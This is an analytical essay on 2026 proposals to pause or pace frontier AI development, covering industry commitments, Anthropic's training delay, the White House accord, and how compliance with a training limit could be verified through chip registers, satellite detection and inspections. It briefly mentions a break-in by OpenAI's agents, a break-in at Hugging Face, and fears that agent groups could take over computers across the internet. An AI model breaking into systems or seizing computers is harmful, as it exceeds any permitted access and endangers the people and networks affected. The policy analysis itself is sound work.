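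That July more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

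The request is modest, but the signatories differ about what should come next. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

Critics accused the signatories of wanting rules that would protect their own companies, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The last charge is partly fair, since nothing prevents a company from slowing its own research. The signatories answer that any company that does so alone would lose ground to its competitors.

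Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. The company gave few details but named the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. It said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and that each would need a credible way to show it had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was sincere and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

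Amodei set out his own plan in September. He had two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The other was the break-in by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps, which he thinks need not happen strictly in order:

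- Embedded evaluators: each company gives outside experts roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help judge whether its models behave as intended. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
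- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hopes that companies will take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators will confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But his essay does not say how fast the industry as a whole should move, so evaluators could confirm that a company was careful but not whether it was slow enough.

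Leaders of other companies, including OpenAI, made their own commitments at about the same time, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Anthropic had already announced some temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than case-by-case decisions by companies.

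### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

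Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay's effect using the group's computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect.

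Both judgements can be right, since a delay may reduce Anthropic's lead without slowing the field. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, and its competitors did not pause at all. The figure of two to three days depends on the forecasters' assumption that research, increasingly done by AI, will drive progress. If large training runs matter more than they assume, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back by more than a few days.

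Amodei also proposed an industry-wide rule that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The rule is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

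*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this rule with the AI Futures Project's model. The table lists the paper's results for superintelligence alongside Lifland's median estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
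|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A two-week wait has more effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model. It still gains little time, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the same simulation, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even with those assumptions, the time gained is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

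Some critics think no version of pacing is enough. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrected the lower speed from 50 to 85, a slowdown of only 5 kilometres an hour.

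Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has published its own plan for an international agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It has since suggested, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

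### What governments have agreed

The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

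The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials from the president's AI task force met all six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. A news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding".

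None of the reported commitments limits how large a model a company may train or how quickly it may do so. The accord resembles the 1958 halt in nuclear testing in that both relied on promises each party could withdraw, but the 1958 halt did stop tests. The auditors could still matter later, because a rule limiting the pace of training would need people inside the companies who knew what the companies were training. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

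The United States and China have agreed on less than a pause. During a state visit by President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The plan by Scher and colleagues puts a hotline among its early steps, well before any limit on training. Amodei applauds the announced hotline and wants the United States to seek more coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

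### The case against any pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his main fear is that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American pause longer than that would therefore give up the lead. Supporters of a treaty agree that the lead is short. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

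That is a strong argument against a unilateral pause. It is much weaker against a treaty that also binds China, because it then applies only if China would refuse to join or would join and cheat.

The loss of benefits is a harder objection to answer, because it applies even if every country complies. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a decades-long pause of diseases that AI could have cured. The draft treaty would reduce this loss by allowing existing models and specialised research, such as drug discovery, but it would prohibit the more capable general models from which he expects the greatest benefits.

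How much this should count depends on the chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that doing so would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an international agreement anyway.

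Opponents can also argue that a pause would hold back safety research, since the best way to learn how powerful models fail is to study them. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But this is a stronger argument for continued access to today's models, which the draft treaty allows, than for building more powerful ones. Some also hope that more capable AI could do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because people would have to rely on that AI before knowing whether it was safe.

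Enforcement has its own risks. A government that registers chips, supervises data centres and tracks researchers could misuse these powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a worse threat to freedom. They say less about the risk of war. If one country bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, a promise by treaty members not to call it aggression might not prevent retaliation, especially if the country attacked had never joined the treaty.

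A pause might also favour the companies that already lead. Under the draft treaty, they could keep selling models trained above the limit, while no newcomer could legally train a competitor of the same size. Critics of a narrower proposal accused the July signatories of seeking rules in their own interest, and a full halt would give those critics better grounds for suspicion.

### The proposals compared

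Of the proposals below, only Anthropic's delay has stopped any training.

| Proposal | What stops | Who must comply | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories, voluntarily at first | Not specified | At least six months pass |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some AI research | Member states, which may also use force against others | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Governments become confident that developers can build superintelligence safely |
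| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | An international effort would develop the tools | Not specified |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Nothing, though progress slows | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors whom the companies hire | No end date reported |
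| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic | Anthropic, which has also admitted outside evaluators | Planned start in January 2027, or later if needed |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Frontier companies, if lawmakers require it | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | 60 to 90 days pass, unless the agency extends the wait |
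| Lifland's pause, December 2026 | AI research and development | The United States first, then other countries by agreement | Left to negotiation | Developers know how to build safe AI, or talks with China fail |

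## Whether a breach of an AI pause could be detected

A pause on some AI training depends on others noticing if the training continues. Governments faced the same problem with earlier moratoria and test bans, and their success in detecting breaches depended mostly on the traces a breach left. The table compares those traces with the ones left by an AI training run above an agreed limit.

| Breach | What it leaves behind | Who can notice | Legal activity it resembles | How long discovery takes |
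|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the air | Radioactive debris, a pressure wave, a burst of radio waves | Any government with the right sensors | Almost none | Hours to days |
| Small underground nuclear test | A weak tremor | Seismologists, if they have a station close enough | A chemical explosion (it can also pass for an earthquake) | Minutes for the tremor, but years of dispute over its cause |
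| Killing protected whales | Meat, products and false records | Observers on board, laboratories that test meat | A catch of permitted species | 45 years from the start of the Soviet fraud to its exposure |
| Mine in Antarctica | Ships, machinery and buildings | Satellite analysts and inspectors | Almost none | Probably less time than it takes to build the mine |
| Prospecting in Antarctic seas | Seismic records and a ship's track | People who follow ships or read the operator's documents | A scientific survey | A year or more, with the purpose still in dispute |
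| Birth of a cloned child | A child with another person's DNA | Someone who knows whose DNA to compare | An ordinary birth | Possibly for ever, unless someone talks |
| AI training above a limit | Heat, electricity use and a building full of chips | Satellite analysts at large sites, inspectors at small ones | Running existing models for customers | Unknown, because no such limit exists yet |

In several of these cases, observers detected activity but could not prove that it was forbidden. Seismologists recorded the tremor near Lop Nur, and foreign delegates could see that the Soviet Union had more whaling fleets than it needed. Atmospheric nuclear tests and Antarctic mines are much easier to detect because almost nothing legal looks like them. AI training is one of the harder cases because it needs a building full of chips, as does running a chatbot for millions of users.

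### What a training run leaves behind

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. These chips depend on very few suppliers, including TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). An AI chip contains so much of this memory that inspectors could easily tell it from a phone chip.

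AI chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which makes cooling equipment the most useful sign of a large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, works out what sites of different sizes would look like from outside. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts day and night and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet they fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

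Smaller sites are much less distinctive. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records can help too, since most commercial buildings use less power at night and data centres do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. A steady demand for 10 megawatts would therefore give investigators reason to look more closely but would not prove that the site held AI chips.

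Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. They base this figure on a single test by Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have more than public images. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that others could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

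### When a run stops being conspicuous

An example from Scher and colleagues helps to connect the size of a site with the size of a training run. Sixteen H100s, working at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time they need to reach 10²² operations is

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

A run with a hundred times as many operations takes a hundred times as long. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ and 200 years to reach 10²⁶, so anyone who wanted a larger model would need more chips:

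number of chips = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × training time).

One H100 performs about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Dividing by that number gives the third column of the table. The power figures assume one kilowatt per chip, including surrounding equipment.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
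|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7.3 days | 2 | 2 kilowatts | Nothing to see |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 130 | 0.13 megawatts | A container or a room with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ | 20 years | 1,300 | 1.3 megawatts | A building cooled like a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁶ | 200 years | 13,000 | 13 megawatts | A small building with unusually heavy cooling |
| 10²⁷ | 2,000 years | 130,000 | 130 megawatts | A very large data centre |

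A three-month training run therefore stops being easy to spot once it shrinks to somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations. This boundary is approximate because a longer run needs fewer chips, and newer chips do more computation in the same space.

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ is far below that boundary. About 130 chips could exceed it in three months, at a site that satellite analysts could not tell from an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think that those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Their plan therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, so that inspectors do not have to search for buildings.

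### Counting the chips

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the total at 20.2 million. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house about 15 percent, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

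Most of those chips are probably in ordinary companies and universities that have never published a list of their chips. Even a register that covered 99 percent of the chips would miss about 200,000. If those were all as powerful as an H100, they could do fifteen 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time.

Satellites reduce this danger because analysts would have a good chance of finding any site that held 13,000 of the missing chips. The register matters most for smaller sites. The draft restricts research on spreading training across many small sites because spreading it this way would weaken both checks.

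New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors could follow them from the factory. The draft would bar any factory that inspectors could not monitor from making AI chips. AI chips are usually used for only a few years, so the untracked stock would gradually lose its value. This works only if inspectors can enter every relevant factory, including those in China, which has begun to produce its own notable AI chips.

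Researchers have given less attention to finding hidden chips than to monitoring known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors, but two had no measures for finding hidden data centres. One of the two was *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a "Compute Pause Button".

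### Inspectors and chips that report on themselves

Inspectors could start work at known data centres without waiting for new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by combining visits with equipment left on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

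Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, a comparable number of sites. But the estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and a site of that size could break the draft treaty's limit. Governments would first have to move the chips into fewer buildings, as the draft requires.

Inspectors would need to watch large sites all the time, not just visit occasionally, because a forbidden run there could be very short. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, and the draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. An underground nuclear test is over in seconds, but it leaves radioactive material in the rock for inspectors to find. A training run leaves a model file, which people can copy, and perhaps some records.

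Chips with built-in monitoring or limits on their use would make a breach easier to detect. Under one design, offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new code from the authorities. Other designs would cap the number of operations or limit how many chips can work together. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely heavily on such designs but admit that not all of them are ready.

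Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop verification mechanisms that a skilled government could not secretly defeat. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. They hope technicians could retrofit existing chips with them in one or two years, but only if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

### People who know about secret work

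Research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It therefore suggests that governments could set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interview researchers and those close to them, and search financial records for suspicious hiring or chip rentals.

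Published research can also contain clues to a breach. IAEA analysts already read the open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and others could do the same for AI. If the evidence pointed to a particular laboratory, an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve a search.

The earlier cases give mixed evidence about whistleblowers. An insider helped expose Hwang Woo-suk's false cloning results, but the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans kept quiet, and the true Soviet whaling records came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hwang worked in a democracy, where the informant could go to the press. A researcher in a secret government project would take a much greater risk, even with the draft treaty's promise of asylum.

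### Telling training from legal work

Inspectors inside a data centre still have to work out what its chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require slow cables at sites allowed only to run models. The difference is less clear for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of it consists of running the model.

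Inspectors could also ask operators to record every job and then rerun a random sample to see whether the results matched. If a share f of the recorded work is false and inspectors rerun n pieces, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the records were false, inspectors who reran 300 of them would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. They would need to be that thorough because 1 percent of a year's computation on 100,000 H100s is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the draft's limit. This calculation assumes that inspectors know about every chip at the site and that a rerun always exposes a false record.

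Inspectors would find it harder to judge what people are using a finished model for. A model that answers customers' questions and a model that designs better training methods may use the same chips in the same way. Because models now do a growing share of AI research, inspectors would have to examine the content of the models' work. AI companies already monitor their models for some uses, such as requests for help with biological weapons, but nobody knows whether that monitoring is comprehensive.

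Monitoring the pace of AI development requires even more access than monitoring a halt. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators embedded in the company would check such figures, which satellites could not provide. But the evaluators would have Anthropic's permission, and an international agreement would need similar access to companies that had not volunteered, including Chinese ones.

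### When better algorithms make the limit out of date

A limit on training compute assumes that dangerous models need a lot of it, and this is becoming less true. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

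According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models. He said that relying on it had already left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a California AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

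On these figures, a training limit that satellites can check may not pause much. Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. A three-month run of that size would need about 130,000 H100s, which other governments could hardly miss, but the limit would have allowed most of this year's Claude models. A limit of 10²⁴ would stop such models, but other governments could not enforce it by watching from outside. They would need chip records and inspectors.

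The gap grows as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the number of chips needed for a 90-day run after t years is

N × 3⁻ᵗ,

where N is the number needed today. A model that needs 13,000 H100s now would need about 4,300 in a year and 1,400 in two. It would pass the 10,000 mark, below which satellites become unreliable, in about three months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of average progress in a single step.

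Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one with less training compute. This would keep the rule up to date but make it harder to check, since each reduction would bring smaller sites under it. The draft treaty's ban on some AI research is meant to slow these efficiency gains, but inspectors would find research the hardest activity to detect.

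A different measure might avoid part of the problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when a company improves its algorithms as well as when it uses more chips. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw several drawbacks. Loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure it, so a loss limit would not help reveal a secret project.

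### Inspections that reveal too much

Almost all of these checks would work better with more access, but governments may refuse to give it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but they may also reveal where its forces are weak or how to attack them. The other side may then prefer using that knowledge to keeping the agreement.

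Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitor detects secret arming in a given period and λ the chance that the arming succeeds in that period. Let k be its cost, G what the cheater gains if it succeeds, and S the benefit that the cheater loses if the agreement ends. As in the model by Downs and colleagues, δ is the weight given to the next period. Cheating does not pay as long as

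δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k.

The agreement deters cheating when the expected punishment exceeds the expected gain minus the cost. The punishment is losing the benefits of the agreement, which happens if the monitor detects the work, or if the work succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. Detection does not have to be certain, but it has to be more likely when cheating is quick or the prize is large.

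Some invented numbers show how much speed matters. With δ at 0.95, S at 5, G at 15 and k at 0.5, the monitor needs about an 11 percent chance of detecting secret work that has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success rises to 20 percent, the monitor needs about a 37 percent chance of detecting the work. AI that speeds up AI research could raise a secret project's chance of success in this way.

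The model also sets a maximum level of access, above which the monitor learns so much that the inspected state is no longer safe. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to be confident of compliance is below that maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with several cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without full inspections, Iraq could not convince other governments that it had stopped. Khrushchev's admission that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness also fits the argument.

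The historian Robert Kaufman found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the limits on large warships that the great powers agreed to between the world wars. His finding weakens the claim that they could agree to these limits because spies could reliably check the numbers. Governments may have agreed because they believed, often wrongly, that they could detect cheating.

Civilian uses make verification harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is deeply integrated, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

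Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart because the same chips can serve a hospital, a bank or an intelligence agency. Inspections could also expose secrets, since a data centre may hold customers' data and models worth billions of dollars. The draft treaty largely avoids the first problem by banning large training runs for almost any purpose, but governments would then have to give up valuable civilian models as well.

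Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at sites that belong to civilian companies in a country with a free press, where outsiders already know a lot and few military secrets are nearby. This describes many American data centres better than Chinese ones, so the two governments might see very different risks in the same inspection rules. Military data centres would be sensitive in both countries.

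Scher and colleagues propose limiting what inspectors learn by letting them examine training data only under supervision and barring them from taking storage devices away. Foreign inspectors would also have less physical access to sensitive sites, which would rely more on automatic equipment. These rules would make the treaty easier to accept, but human inspection would be weakest at military and intelligence sites, where a rival government would most want reassurance. Cryptographic methods that confirm what a chip has done without revealing the data could ease this conflict, but they are not finished.

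A government's view of inspections can also change. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later argument that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible.

### If cheating is invisible

A common objection to an AI pause is that it would restrain only honest countries if others could train models in secret. Kaplan's figures have strengthened this objection. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called them "really bad news for most of the proposed frameworks" that rely on checking compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller groups of chips are enough for dangerous use, publishing the algorithms would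 help secret projects.

Vladimir Nesov, another member of the forum, replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's figure covered most Claude models, and the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. On those guesses, a secret project to reproduce Fable 5.0 in three months would need about 13,000 H100s, close to the size at which satellites become useful for detection.

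This suggests that the draft's low limit could help even if inspectors missed some violations. A run slightly above 10²⁴ operations would break the treaty but would probably not produce a dangerous model. If dangerous abilities require 10²⁶ operations, a project would have to exceed the limit a hundredfold to reach them, and others might discover it before then. But nobody knows how much computation dangerous abilities require, and better algorithms would steadily reduce the amount.

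Monitoring can also deter cheating without detecting it every time. Eisenhower's officials accepted this about nuclear tests, and it follows from Coe and Vaynman's model. Combining several weak methods can make detection fairly likely. If satellite images, chip records and informants each have an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a government hiding a project would try to defeat all three methods.

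Two features of AI make deterrence harder than it was for nuclear tests. A secret Soviet test in 1960 might have improved one warhead, while the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, so a modest chance of exposure might not deter it. False alarms would also be common. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a monitor sometimes misses cheating but never suspects an innocent state, and the dispute over Lop Nur shows that this is unrealistic. A government that found an undeclared building with heavy cooling would have to decide whether to accuse its owner, and an inspection might be the only way to avoid a mistake.

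Secret projects are also a risk without a pause, so supporters of an AI treaty can use McNamara's argument for accepting imperfect verification. A hidden project with a few thousand chips would probably advance more slowly than today's companies, which have far more chips and no limits. This is less reassuring for a country that gives up a large lead, because it would lose some of its protection against a rival that cheats.

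Monitoring would also do little to stop a country from breaking the rules openly, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev in 1961. The owner of a very large declared data centre could expel the inspectors and exceed the draft treaty's limit the same day.

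## Whether an AI pause would last

The Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 through the convention's withdrawal procedure. Both governments had decided they would gain more by leaving, and better monitoring would not have stopped them. As well as monitoring, an agreement's durability depends on what its members give up, what they can still do, how they can leave and what happens to a member that cheats.

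| Agreement | What states gave up | What stayed legal | How a state could leave | Who could punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing halt, 1958 | All nuclear tests | Designing weapons and preparing to test | By announcing it | Rivals, by testing too |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Three months' notice | Rivals, by leaving the treaty |
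| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Most commercial hunting of minke whales | Hunting under objections, reservations and research permits | About six months' notice | The United States, through fishing and trade penalties |
| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | The option to mine later | Scientific surveys | Not before 2053, and only after a failed attempt to change the ban | An arbitral tribunal, which nobody is known to have used |
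| Cloning declaration, 2005 | Almost nothing | Research cloning, where national law allows it | No need, since it binds nobody | National courts, under their own laws |
| Draft AI treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Existing models and specialised AI | 12 months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its larger chip clusters | Members, through sanctions, sabotage or force |

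Of the agreements that restrained something governments badly wanted, only the 1958 nuclear testing halt left no legal substitute, and it collapsed in less than three years. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the whaling moratorium lasted much longer, and both let determined states continue in another form. This pattern fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements need stronger punishment to hold. But two or three cases can't establish a rule, and the 1958 halt also lacked a written text and a notice period, which may have contributed to its collapse.

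Punishment would be harder to rely on for AI. In the model by Downs and colleagues, a state that discovers cheating can punish the cheater in later rounds. If a secret project produced superintelligence, the cheater might be too powerful to punish, so other countries would have to act before the project succeeded. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests that governments could build approved data centres in places where the other side could attack them if cooperation broke down. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, mentions proposals for countries to hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but he assumes that no such system exists yet. In that case, the main penalty for a great power would be damage to its reputation.

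### What a pause would cost

AI companies have far more to lose than the whaling fleets did. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion of it between July and September, 84 percent more than in the same months of 2025. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the year's total at nearly three times the 2024 total.

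Revenue is growing quickly too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic alone reported about $81 billion as of the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The company has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate, so Anthropic is probably counting on much more growth.

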